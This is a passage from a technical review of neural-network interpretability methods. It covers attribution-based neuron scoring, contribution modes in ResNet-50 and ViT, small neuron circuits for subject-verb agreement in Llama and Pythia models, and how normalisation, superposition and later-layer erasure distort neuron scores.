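PCA doesn't recover the modes either. Its first direction gives A, B and C equal weights, and its second gives A and C weights of opposite sign and B a weight of zero. After the averages are subtracted, the two PCA directions and the two modes both reproduce the table exactly, so a perfect fit cannot show which description is right.

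Overlap seems to be common in language models. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) split MLP activations into patterns with non-negative loadings and weights of either sign. They found that the patterns for different weekdays share a core set of neurons, while each day also has neurons of its own. With non-overlapping groups, the core would have to belong to one weekday or form its own group. Amplifying these patterns steered the model's text towards a concept better than amplifying those from published sparse autoencoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, cautions that systematic comparisons at large scale are still limited.

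*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) divides image networks into groups using either the network's weights or squared Spearman correlations between activations. It uses 32 groups for networks trained on ImageNet, and compares each group with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. An unusually large number of the groups were important to the network's performance, although the groups were not always more important on average than the random sets.

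Melander and colleagues did not cluster a correlation matrix of their scores, so it is unclear how much the overlapping modes improved their results. A correlation matrix is simpler to compute and involves fewer choices, but the autoencoder, like biclustering, also shows which images activate each group.

The closest available comparison uses activations. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that PCA, sparse autoencoders and several other methods all approximate a table by a product of two smaller ones and differ only in their constraints. In the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, PCA had a relative error of 0.54, against 0.57 for non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like CODEC, allows no negative weights or loadings. But PCA's patterns changed more when the researchers used different images,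 with an instability score of 0.38 against 0.14 for the non-negative method. The researchers did not report these figures for sparse autoencoders.

Other methods take the output into account without decomposing contributions. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, train an autoencoder to reproduce activations but use gradients to choose which patterns to activate. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) modifies PCA to find directions that matter for the prediction as well as those with high variance.

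### Reconstruction and class correlation

On average, CODEC's modes reproduced 85% of the variation in the contributions (an R² of 0.85), and autoencoders trained on activations reached 84%. Both sets of modes fit their own data about equally well, so differences in fit are unlikely to explain other differences between them.

A good fit also does not show that the modes are the right ones. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) warn in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that small changes in a sparse autoencoder's settings can lead to very different patterns with similar errors. Melander and colleagues got nearly identical results when they repeated their training with other random seeds, but they added up all modes related to the same class before comparing two runs. The totals for each class are therefore stable, but the individual modes may not be. Larger dictionaries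 also produced more modes related to classes while the totals hardly changed, so the number of modes is not a count of the network's functions.

To find out what the modes represent, the researchers correlated each mode's loadings with a list with a 1 for every image of a given class and a 0 for every other image. They counted a mode as related to a class if the correlation exceeded 0.2. Contribution modes were more closely related to classes than activation modes were, especially in the middle blocks. Contribution modes were also more closely related to classes than single channels.

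A correlation of 0.2 is far above chance for 50,000 images, but it is not strong. A mode that is active on 10 of a class's 50 images and on 40 other images has a correlation of about 0.2 with the class, even though it misses 80% of the class and 80% of the images that activate it belong to other classes.

### Class information in the target

The comparison with activations is flawed because the target is the logit of the class the network predicts, so the contributions contain information about the prediction that the same channels' activations may lack.

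In an extreme case, a channel that detects nothing can have a contribution that correlates strongly with a class. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 on every image, raises the "black widow" logit by 5 and affects no other logit. Its activation never varies, so it has no relation to any class. But its contribution is 5 whenever the network predicts "black widow" and 0 otherwise, so it matches that prediction exactly. If the network correctly classifies 38 of the 50 black widow images and also predicts "black widow" for 12 other images, the contribution has a correlation of 0.76 with the true class.

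Melander and colleagues point out that their method does not use the class labels. However, a good classifier's output is a close substitute for the label, so information from the target could explain the whole difference in class correlation between contributions and activations.

*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) analyses a related problem in methods that score parts of an input, such as words in a medical note. It proves that scores computed for the true label can reveal that label. Scores computed for the predicted label don't do this on average, because the prediction depends only on the input, but they can make the predicted class look more likely than it is. By the same reasoning, CODEC's contributions contain no information about the true class beyond what is in the image. But here they are compared with activations in one block, and they add information from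 all the later blocks, where much of the classification takes place.

Three results suggest that the target is not the whole explanation. First, the target changes from image to image just as much in early blocks, yet few modes there are related to classes, so a class's images must also have similar contributions in a given block. Second, some modes respond to the same feature in several classes. Two modes related to "violin", for example, also respond to features such as shiny wood and hands in images of other classes. These are selected examples, but a mode that only reflected the network's prediction would not behave this way. Third, in a transformer, activation modes were more closely related to classes than contribution modes, even though the target also depended on the predicted class.

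Even so, none of these results measures the target's effect in the middle blocks of ResNet-50, where it could account for anything from a small part to all of the advantage. The higher dimensionality of the contributions could also come partly or entirely from the target. Each class average uses mostly a different logit, so two classes with identical average activations could still have very different average contributions.

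A simple control would be to choose a random class for each image and score the channels against its logit. Because the choice doesn't depend on the image, any correlation between the modes and the chosen classes would have to come from the target. Another option is to score the channels against the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread and doesn't single out a class. The CODEC code offers this target, but the paper does not report class correlations for it. The paper does report results for the difference between the two highest logits, with similar sparsity and an R² above 0.85 in the four blocks tested. That target also changes with the predicted class, so it can't resolve the problem.

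### Removing and keeping channels

Ablation is a better test because it changes the network. For each class, Melander and colleagues took the mode most related to it and ranked the channels by their weight in that mode. They either removed the top channels or kept only those. In both cases, they measured accuracy on the class and on another class chosen at random.

For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels (about 20 in a block with 1,024), chosen from the two most closely related modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others. Across the classes tested, removing fewer channels was enough to eliminate the network's ability to recognise a class when they were chosen using contribution modes rather than activation modes. The effect became much stronger between blocks 6 and 7.

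The method also worked for dogs as a whole, which ImageNet divides into many breeds. The researchers added up all modes that correlated above 0.2 with dog images. Removing the top channels of this combined mode in blocks 12 to 15 left the network unable to classify dogs but largely able to classify other images.

Class correlation could not have shown this, because a channel can respond to one class without helping the network recognise it. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained a small image network to make its channels 2.5 times less selective for classes and found no loss of accuracy. Measuring each class separately also matters, because an average over all classes can hide most of a unit's effect. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit whose removal lowered accuracy over 365 types of places only from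 50.6% to 50.4%, but the loss fell unevenly across the classes.

However, the choice of target also favours contributions in this test. A channel's contribution on a black widow image estimates how much the network's top logit, usually the "black widow" logit, depends on that channel. The test then checks whether removing channels grouped by these contributions makes the network worse at recognising black widows. Activation modes were built without this information about the channels' effects. The result is good evidence that the contributions reflect real causal effects, but weaker evidence that the modes are functional units.

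It would help separate the two to run a comparison without modes, by averaging each channel's contributions over all black widow images and removing the channels with the highest averages. If this did as much damage, the grouping step added nothing to the test. Melander and colleagues found a correlation of 0.6 between a mode for "panda" and the average contributions on panda images, so the two methods would probably select somewhat different channels. They do not report removing the channels with the highest averages.

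The researchers also used the same images to find the modes, match them to classes and measure accuracy. Testing on separate images would make the size of the effect more certain. The reuse matters less for the advantage over activation modes, because the researchers selected and tested both kinds of mode in the same way.

With only the selected channels kept, the network could accurately classify only the target class. The reported accuracies alone don't show that these channels are sufficient to recognize the class, because a network that answered "black widow" for every image would also have 100% accuracy on black widows and 0% on every other class. Ruling this out would require counting how many other images the reduced network labels as black widows. The dog experiment produced a similar result, with accuracy close to zero on other classes. If a correct answer there means naming the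 right breed, a network that always answered with the same breed would not produce this result.

### Weaker effects in a vision transformer

Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to ViT-B, a 12-block image transformer that represents each patch of an image as a token. They summed each neuron's contributions over all tokens, as they had over positions in ResNet-50. They used the probability of the predicted class as the target instead of its logit, so the results are not directly comparable with those for ResNet-50.

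In the residual stream and the attention layers, activation modes correlated more closely with classes than contribution modes did. Yet contribution modes worked better in the ablation tests, particularly in late blocks. In the second half of the network, removing the main parts of a class's activation mode from the residual stream harmed other classes more than the class itself. The researchers suggest that these parts carry information about the class but work against it. Class correlation therefore cannot explain why contribution modes did better in this test, although contributions still had the advantage of measuring effects on the predicted class.

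The effects were weaker than in ResNet-50. Removing all the neurons of one MLP layer lowered performance by only about 10%, because the residual stream carries information around the layer. No group of neurons within the layer could therefore have a much larger effect. In the last MLP layers, removing either kind of mode had no specific effect on its class, even though both kinds remained closely related to classes. The researchers also think that adding up contributions over tokens may not suit transformers, which, unlike convolutional networks, don't apply the same filters at every position.

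### What the modes leave out

Because the modes contain only positive contributions, they miss channels that lower the top logit, and they can also miss channels that help the network by lowering a competing logit. If a channel lowers the logit for "tarantula" on images of black widows and doesn't affect the logit for "black widow", its contribution is zero, even though it may determine the answer. Using the difference between the two highest logits would detect that channel whenever "tarantula" had the second-highest logit.

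Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC beyond classifiers, to small networks that predict how cells in the retina respond to natural scenes. The target was surprisal, a measure of how unusual the cells' combined response is. Different combinations of modes drove the cells at different times, which helped explain why a cell's receptive field changes with the scene. Although surprisal doesn't switch from one output to another, its slope depends on which cells are responding unusually, so the contributions still contain some information about the responses that the researchers compared with the modes.

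For language models, the paper reports only how long scoring takes. On Gemma-3n, an open-weight Google model with 5.44 billion parameters, integrated gradients took about 8 seconds to score a 128-token text, so scoring a million texts one at a time would take about three months. A rule that multiplies activations by a normalised gradient took 0.72 seconds, or about eight days for a million texts. The researchers did not train an autoencoder on these scores or look for groups of neurons in the model.

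## Whether the highest-scoring neurons carry the behaviour

The columns of a neuron correlation matrix represent a language model's highest-scoring neurons, and grouping these neurons would reveal nothing about how the model works if they had little influence on its output. Researchers can test their influence before computing any correlations, by keeping only the top-ranked neurons or removing them, and measuring the effect on the model's answers.

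### A test on subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues ran this test on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, using their task of choosing between singular and plural verbs. The task has four types of sentence, from the simple "The parents" to "The secretaries near the cars", where the noun nearest the verb is not the subject. For each type, they scored the MLP neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and selected those with the highest average scores. They then tested these neurons, called a circuit, on 40 new pairs.

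The first test keeps the circuit and sets every other MLP neuron to its average activation. The result is the share of the model's verb preference that survives:

faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, and m_none is the value of m when every MLP neuron is set to its average. If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with no neurons kept and 3.8 with only the circuit kept, faithfulness is 0.95. The second test removes the circuit and computes the same share, which should be close to 0. The paper calls this measure completeness, but it is unrelated to the property of the same name, which is that scores add up.

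When neurons were scored with RelP, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. The paper's abstract gives a figure of about 100 neurons to control the behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so 200 is about 0.04% of them.

Setting a neuron to its average preserves whatever it contributes equally to all the sentences, such as a signal that a verb comes next, and the attention layers keep running. The 200 neurons are therefore enough to choose between "is" and "are", but not to produce a verb without these other contributions.

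Arora and colleagues still found small circuits of MLP neurons when they scored the neurons on single sentences with a baseline of zero, instead of on paired sentences. This is closer to how a researcher would build a correlation matrix from ordinary text.

The selected neurons are also spread across layers and token positions. In a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the high-scoring neurons at the subject and the preposition were generally in middle layers and responded to whether the noun was plural. Those at the last word were in very late layers and responded to the form of the verb. A matrix restricted to one layer or to the last token would omit part of this mechanism.

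### Neurons compared with learned features

The main alternative to neurons is features, which are patterns that a sparse autoencoder learns from a model's activations. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with features from published autoencoders that have eight times as many features as the representation has dimensions.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits needed somewhat more units than feature circuits, but switching to RelP closed the gap. The choice of where to measure in the MLP made a larger difference. Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the entries of the MLP's output vector. Each of those entries mixes all 14,336 neurons in the layer, and earlier comparisons that used them made neurons look much worse than features.

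RelP's advantage may not extend to larger components. On a benchmark that ranks whole attention heads and MLP layers, it had an average error of 0.08, the same as a method that uses one ordinary gradient.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" on the instruction-tuned version of the model. They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the target, the sum of the five highest logits. They excluded 12 neurons by hand because these scored highly on every dataset.

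For the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They tested each group by steering, or multiplying its activations by a constant. A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, and 0 ablates the group.

Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering changed the most likely answer for every group except "state", whose members had also passed the score threshold. The researchers chose one multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group. Multipliers below 0 or above 1 can push neurons far beyond their usual activations, so steering is weaker evidence than ablation about what the neurons normally do.

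More systematic evidence comes from a single neuron, the highest-scoring one in the "say a capital" group, which has the automatic description 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. Varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

Even such an important neuron could be inconspicuous in a correlation matrix built only from questions about capitals, because its scores might hardly vary.

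### Ranking neurons by a label

A researcher who already knows which property to look for can rank neurons by how well their scores separate examples with that property from examples without it. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

AUROC = P(score with the property > score without it)

The AUROC is the probability that a random example from one set scores higher than a random example from the other. Suppose a neuron scores 5 and 3 on two French prompts, and 4, 1 and 0 on three prompts in other languages. The French prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 means that neither set tends to score higher. Values near 0 are as informative as values near 1, but the order is reversed.

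Arora and colleagues used this ranking to find neurons related to the last digit of a sum, and applied it to questions about opposites. The 54 prompts about opposites asked for the opposite of one of six words, such as "hot" or "small", in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons separated the languages well, and tens separated the words or the scale they belong to, such as temperature. None of the neurons represented "opposite" across all the prompts, and no single neuron controlled the language of the answer.

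Each language has six prompts and the other eight have 48 in total, so a random order would put all six at the top about once in 26 million tries. Many neurons reached that perfect score, which chance cannot explain. The cut-off of 0.9 or 0.1 is looser, and across the nine languages about four in every 1,000 neurons with random scores would pass it.

A neuron can have a perfect AUROC for a trivial reason. One of the neurons that perfectly separated English from the other languages is in the first layer, and its description refers to the word "Answer". A German neuron responds to "Ant", presumably because "Antwort" is German for "answer". These neurons may distinguish the languages only because the prompts contain different words for the same instruction.

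Label-based ranking assesses each neuron separately, so it does not show which neurons act together. Suppose two neurons have these scores on seven prompts:

| Prompts | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| First French prompt | 10 | 1 |
| Second French prompt | 1 | 10 |
| Third French prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Four prompts in other languages | 0 | 0 |

Two neurons each have an AUROC of 1 for French, but their scores have a correlation of only about 0.005, so a correlation matrix would not group them even though a list of French neurons would include both. A matrix can also reveal a group whose shared property nobody thought to label. The two methods work well together. For example, the matrix can be used to find a group without labels, and labels can then be used to compute the AUROC of the group's total score.

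Arora and colleagues also estimated causal links between neurons by scoring one neuron's effect on another's activation. When they started from the top 1,000 neurons in the agreement task, about 100,000 links preserved over 80% of the verb preference. A link indicates that one neuron drives another, whereas a correlation can arise just because two neurons contribute on the same inputs.

### How far the scoring rules agree

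If two reasonable scoring rules selected different neurons, the groups would depend on the choice of rule. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules on pythia-1b, a small open model whose training checkpoints are available. The task was again verb agreement, with prompts like "The key to the cabinet".

One comparison was between scores that count different paths from a neuron to the answer. A total-effect score follows the gradient through all later layers. The direct-effect score that Yao and colleagues used blocks paths through other MLPs but allows those through attention, so it includes more than direct logit attribution does.

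| Rules compared, in the finished model | Shared neurons in the top 50 | Shared neurons in the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| RelP and integrated gradients | 44 | – |
| Direct and total effect | 42 | 356 |
| Baseline of zero and baseline from the paired sentence | 50 | 944 |

The rules largely agree on the highest-scoring neurons. Further down the ranking, direct and total effects share only about a third of their neurons, though this is still far more than the eight or so that two random selections of 1,024 from the model's 131,072 MLP neurons would share. Small differences in weak scores can't fully explain the disagreement, because changing the baseline left 944 neurons in common. The selection of most of the weaker neurons evidently depends on whether the score counts paths through later MLPs.

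Two attribution rules can rank neurons the same way and still give different correlations, because the ranking uses each neuron's average score, whereas the matrix uses how the scores vary around that average. If one rule gives a neuron scores of 1 and 3 on two inputs and another gives it 3 and 1, the averages are equal but the scores move in opposite directions. Comparing each neuron's scores input by input would be a better test of whether the rules give similar correlations.

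### The circuit shrinks during training

Yao and colleagues also looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons at the subject that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for controlling agreement. Necessity is the share of the verb preference lost when the group's activations are replaced with averages. To measure sufficiency, they replaced the group's activations with those from a sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number, and measured how far the verb preference moved towards that of the other sentence. This differs from the earlier sufficiency test, which kept only the group.

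In pythia-1b, this group shrank from about 555 neurons at training step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then grew to 31 by the end of training. The model had already learned the task by step 2,000, when its accuracy was 99.0%, and its final accuracy was 94.8%. Its behaviour therefore stayed fairly stable while the mechanism changed considerably.

The top neurons' share of the influence grows during training under both direct and total effects. The researchers measured how much influence a pool of 1,024 neurons added beyond the attention heads alone, and what share of it the top 16 captured. Under direct effects, the top 16 captured 12% of the added necessity at step 2,000 and 52% at the final step. Under total effects, they captured 11% and 55%. A matrix limited to a few high-scoring neurons would therefore miss most of the mechanism early in training, whichever of the two rules a researcher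 used.

The size of the final circuit also varied among ten separately trained copies of the smaller pythia-410m, though it was usually small. The circuit had between 6 and 58 neurons in eight copies, and 30 and 255 in the two copies whose error rose suddenly during training.

Yao and colleagues then built a smaller circuit for the fully trained pythia-1b, partly by hand, with 18 neurons and one attention head. It was 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. All the components in the part of the model they studied, which had about 6,000 times as many neurons, were together 83% necessary and 88% sufficient. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, the smaller circuit scored 73% and 82%. It failed when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb.

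All 18 neurons ranked within the top 35 under RelP, integrated gradients and total effects. Some neurons that act on the verb prediction oppose the correct form, so a list of only the highest positive scores would miss part of the mechanism. These opposing neurons are also a reason to keep the signs when computing correlations.

### Why the choice of axes matters

All these tests treat a neuron as a meaningful unit, but a score can depend on the axes used to describe a layer. Suppose two neurons have activations h = (1, 1) and weights w = (1, −1) to a logit. Their scores are 1 and −1, so the logit is 0. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns h into (0, √2) and w into (√2, 0). The logit, which is their dot product, is still 0, but both scores are now 0.

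The same rotation can remove an entire column from the correlation matrix:

| Activations | Scores on the original axes | Scores on the rotated axes | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | 3 and −2 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| (2, 3) | 2 and −3 | −1 and 0 | −1 |

The original scores have a correlation of −0.5. After the rotation, one axis accounts for the whole logit and the other always scores 0, so their correlation is undefined. The scores add up to the logit with either set of axes, so we can't use completeness to determine which axes are right.

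The nonlinear function gives a reason to prefer the original axes, because rotating the neurons would change what the network computes. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it turns incoming values of (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the incoming values by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

Researchers call such axes a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with them. No nonlinear function acts separately on each entry of an MLP's output vector. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why circuits made from those entries were so much larger than circuits made from activations.

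Attention heads also lack this property. In pythia-1b, the main head for agreement has a 256-dimensional output, but Yao and colleagues found one direction that carried essentially all of its effect. Intervening on that direction gave a sufficiency of 71%, compared with 68% for the whole head. They had to train a search method to find it because no single entry of the output was an obvious candidate.

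### Neurons with several roles

A privileged basis encourages one feature per neuron but doesn't guarantee it. A model may represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. This works when few features occur together. For example, two neurons could represent three kinds of text, with activations of (1, 0) for Hebrew, (1, 1) for legal language and (0, 1) for DNA sequences. Later layers can tell the three apart, even though each neuron responds to two of them.

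The correlation between two neurons' scores can depend heavily on the discovery data. Suppose two neurons each have a weight of 1 to the target and an activation of either 0 or 1. One kind of text activates only the first neuron, another activates only the second, and a third activates both. If each kind makes up a third of the inputs, the scores have a correlation of −0.5. If each makes up 10% and neither neuron responds to the remaining 70%, the correlation is about 0.38. The network is the same in both cases, but a clustering procedure might group the neurons only in the second.

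Neurons can also have several roles without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of features that are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons. Two neurons might represent only two features, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1), so that each neuron helps represent both. Rotating the axes would give each of these features its own axis, which is impossible for the three kinds of text in two dimensions.

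The neurons in the agreement circuits also have mixed roles. Arora and colleagues describe one that activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another activates positively at the end of phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural verbs and nouns in other languages. Treating positive and negative activations as separate units would help separate these roles, but one sign can still cover several.

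*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng) found that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small percentage of its causal effect. The inputs that activate it less strongly are often very different from those that activate it most. The paper proposes describing each neuron as a weighted combination of concepts. A researcher who names a group of neurons from its top-scoring inputs should also examine inputs with moderate scores, because looking only at the top ones can hide this variety.

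### Neurons or feature dictionaries

The case for learned features, collectively called a dictionary, is that they can separate these roles. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for Hebrew text, legal language and DNA sequences. A human evaluator rated the features as much more interpretable than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

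Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split individual neurons into parts without running the model on any text, in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They observed that a neuron with one coherent meaning tends to affect a few tokens far more than the rest. Their method rotates a neuron's weights to find directions with this property, which they call vocabulary channels. If a neuron contains several channels, its column in the score matrix combines their contributions, and its correlation with another neuron could come from any of them.

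Arora and colleagues argue for starting with neurons because they are the model's actual computation. A dictionary only approximates that computation and leaves an error with no clear interpretation. Learned features can also have several meanings, and training a new dictionary for every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Tracking neurons through training, as Yao and colleagues did, avoids this extra compute. Newer architectures may also make neurons easier to study. For instance, a mixture-of-experts model passes each input through only some of its MLP blocks.

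Anthropic's ratings measure how easily a person can understand a unit, while the agreement tests count how many units control an answer. A neuron with two unrelated roles could get a low rating and still belong to a small circuit that controls the choice of verb, if only one of its roles matters for that choice. Small neuron circuits are therefore compatible with superposition, and readable features don't show that neurons are a poor choice for studying one behaviour.

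Whether neurons or learned features make better columns for a correlation matrix depends on the discovery data. In a narrow dataset such as agreement sentences, a neuron's other roles may rarely come up, so a single column can describe it well. In general web text, all of its roles come up, and the column mixes them. The same calculations work with one column per learned feature, but the groups would then also depend on the dictionary that defines the features.

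## Neurons whose scores misstate their effect

Errors in the scores carry over into the correlation matrix. Some are systematic and come from the computation between a neuron and the logit. A normalisation step can rescale every logit at once, and later layers can remove a neuron's output, make up for its loss or pass its signal on.

### Neurons that rescale the logits

Entropy neurons are in the last MLP layer of a language model. They change how confident the model is in its prediction but rarely which token it predicts. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) traces this to the final normalisation. Entropy neurons have large output vectors, but these point in directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream have almost no direct effect on any logit. An entropy neuron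 makes the residual stream longer by writing in these directions, so the normalisation divides it by a larger number and the logits shrink.

For example, suppose an entropy neuron doubles the scale s, which halves two logits from 2 and 0 to 1 and 0. The probability of the top token falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Direct logit attribution gives the neuron a score of 0 on both logits because its output vector is perpendicular to both unembedding vectors. RelP misses the effect too, since it also treats the scale as a constant.

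The ordinary gradient detects a neuron's effect through the normalisation. Suppose the residual stream is (1, 1.73), the normalisation divides it by its length, 2, and the logit is twice the first entry of the result. The neuron that wrote the 1.73 lowered the logit from 2 to 1. Gradient times activation gives this neuron a score of −0.75, close to its real effect of −1.

To measure the effect in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activations on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the scale free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the scale made no significant difference to the change in the model's loss. For six entropy neurons it made a large difference, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained. They also found entropy neurons in larger models, including LLaMA2 7B.

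An entropy neuron can still correlate with other neurons in a matrix of direct scores, because correlation ignores the size of the scores. If the target is a fixed logit, the neuron's score is its activation times a tiny weight, divided by s. The score therefore correlates with those of neurons active on the same inputs, even if the neuron has almost no effect on that logit. Dropping every column of tiny scores would prevent this, but it would also remove neurons that affect confidence. Entropy neurons also change s, which can make other neurons' direct scores rise and fall together.

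Letting the scale vary creates a new problem if the target is a raw logit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a target logit of −77.8 for GPT-2. Suppose the top two logits are −78 and −80, and an entropy neuron moves both 10% closer to zero, to −70.2 and −72. The top logit rises by 7.8, so the neuron appears to support the answer, but the answer's lead falls from 2 to 1.8.

Rescaling is one reason a raw logit and a logit difference can differ on whether a component helps. *Through the Looking Glass* compared the two measures and found that they typically gave opposite directions for an effect in 39% of cases in GPT-2, 30% in OLMo-2 1B and 5% in Qwen2.5 1.5B. A logit difference is therefore a safer target than a raw logit, though the entropy of the output would be better still for studying entropy neurons.

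Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fixed the problem by changing the model rather than the score. They replaced each varying scale in the GPT-2 models with a constant. After fine-tuning, the models' predictions were only slightly worse. They then compared direct logit attribution for attention heads in GPT-2 Small with the exact direct effect, which they found by subtracting a head's output and normalising again. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model and zero in the model without the varying scale.

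Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest entropy neurons, which they call confidence neurons, in GPT-2 Medium. This increased the original model's loss but had no effect on the modified model. The modified model was also overconfident, as expected if these neurons normally reduce confidence.

Changing how normalisation is treated did not make gradient-based estimates of activation patching more accurate, at least for the residual stream on 480 prompts about the recipient of an object. Other nonlinearities apparently cause most of the error, so treating normalisation better would not be enough to make gradient scores reliable.

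### Batch normalisation

Image networks such as ResNet-50 use batch normalisation, which causes a different error. During training, it rescales each channel using the average and spread of the current batch of images. Afterwards the average and spread are fixed, so it just multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another.

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) tested whether the sum of a layer's gradient-times-activation scores correlates with the logit, using 20 random logits and all the ImageNet validation images. In networks without batch normalisation, the correlation was close to 1 for most layers and broke down only for very early layers and pixels. In networks with batch normalisation, it was significantly lower.

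The added constant is a likely cause. Suppose batch normalisation turns a value x into (x − 4)/2. A value of 6 becomes 1, but the slope is 0.5, so slope times value gives 3. The excess of 2 then passes through later layers, and how much of it reaches the logit depends on which neurons are active for that image. Integrated gradients avoids this error because it attributes the change from a baseline. When x rises from 0 to 6, the output rises from −2 to 1, a change of 3. Melander and colleagues' scores for ResNet-50 should therefore add up to the change in the logit from its baseline value, apart from the error of using only ten points.

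The error may leave correlations between individual neurons intact. But the entries of the covariance matrix no longer add up to the variance of the logit, so a researcher can't use them to calculate how much of that variance a group of neurons explains. Without batch normalisation, individual neurons' scores can still be wrong when their total closely follows the logit, because errors in different scores can cancel.

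### Output that a later layer removes

Direct logit attribution assumes that whatever a component writes to the residual stream stays there. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a counterexample in GELU-4L, a small transformer with four layers. They followed the output of one attention head in the first layer, using the ratio

(stream · head output) / (head output · head output)

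This ratio is 1 if the head's output is fully present in the stream and 0 if none of it remains. It stayed near 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight attention heads wrote roughly the opposite vector. Together they removed 91% of the output in the median case, leaving a ratio of 0.12. When the researchers hid the first head's output from these six heads, the ratio after that layer was 0.91, so most of the removal was a response to that output.

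The first head still received large direct scores. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head seemed to favour "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text while the rest of the model kept the original prompt. The head's score hardly changed, so the head could not have been using the prompt to choose the word. Over 30 samples of training text, its scores correlated at −0.70 with those of the six heads that erased its output.

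The same can happen with MLP neurons. In a made-up example, W1 and W2 write to the residual stream, and E, in a later layer, removes everything they wrote:

| Input | Score of W1 | Score of W2 | Score of E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | −9 | 0 |

E has a correlation of −1 with both writers, so a method that uses absolute values would put all three neurons in one group, even though the group contributes nothing to the logit. Setting negative correlations to zero does not solve the problem, because W1 and W2 still have a correlation of 1 with each other. A matrix for their layer alone would show a bright block for W1 and W2 and omit E.

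A total-effect score corrects the writers' scores to 0 because it includes E's response, an equal and opposite change in E's output whenever a writer's activation increases. But E keeps its negative scores and so looks like a neuron that opposes the answer, because removing E alone would let the writers' output reach the logit.

More recent evidence suggests that partial erasure is common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers write, over about 100,000 tokens. In the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, vectors from adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while those from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. If two layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote. GPT-2 and Phi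 did not show this pattern, so tests on GPT-2 may underestimate the problem in other models.

The reversal applies to only some directions in a layer's output. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how the next layer would respond to a small change in each of the strongest directions. In layers that showed the effect, the next layer tended either to cancel a direction completely or to amplify it by about half. MLP layers did most of the cancelling. When the researchers scaled up the earlier layer's output, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion, so it was responding to that output directly.

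These measurements concern the outputs of whole layers, so they don't show how many individual neurons have misleading scores. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, so direct scores from those layers need the most checking.

### When other components compensate

Ablation can also be misleading. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla on prompts that ask for facts. They compared each layer's direct score on the top token with how far that token's logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct score, although they had expected it to fall by at least as much, since ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute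 more.

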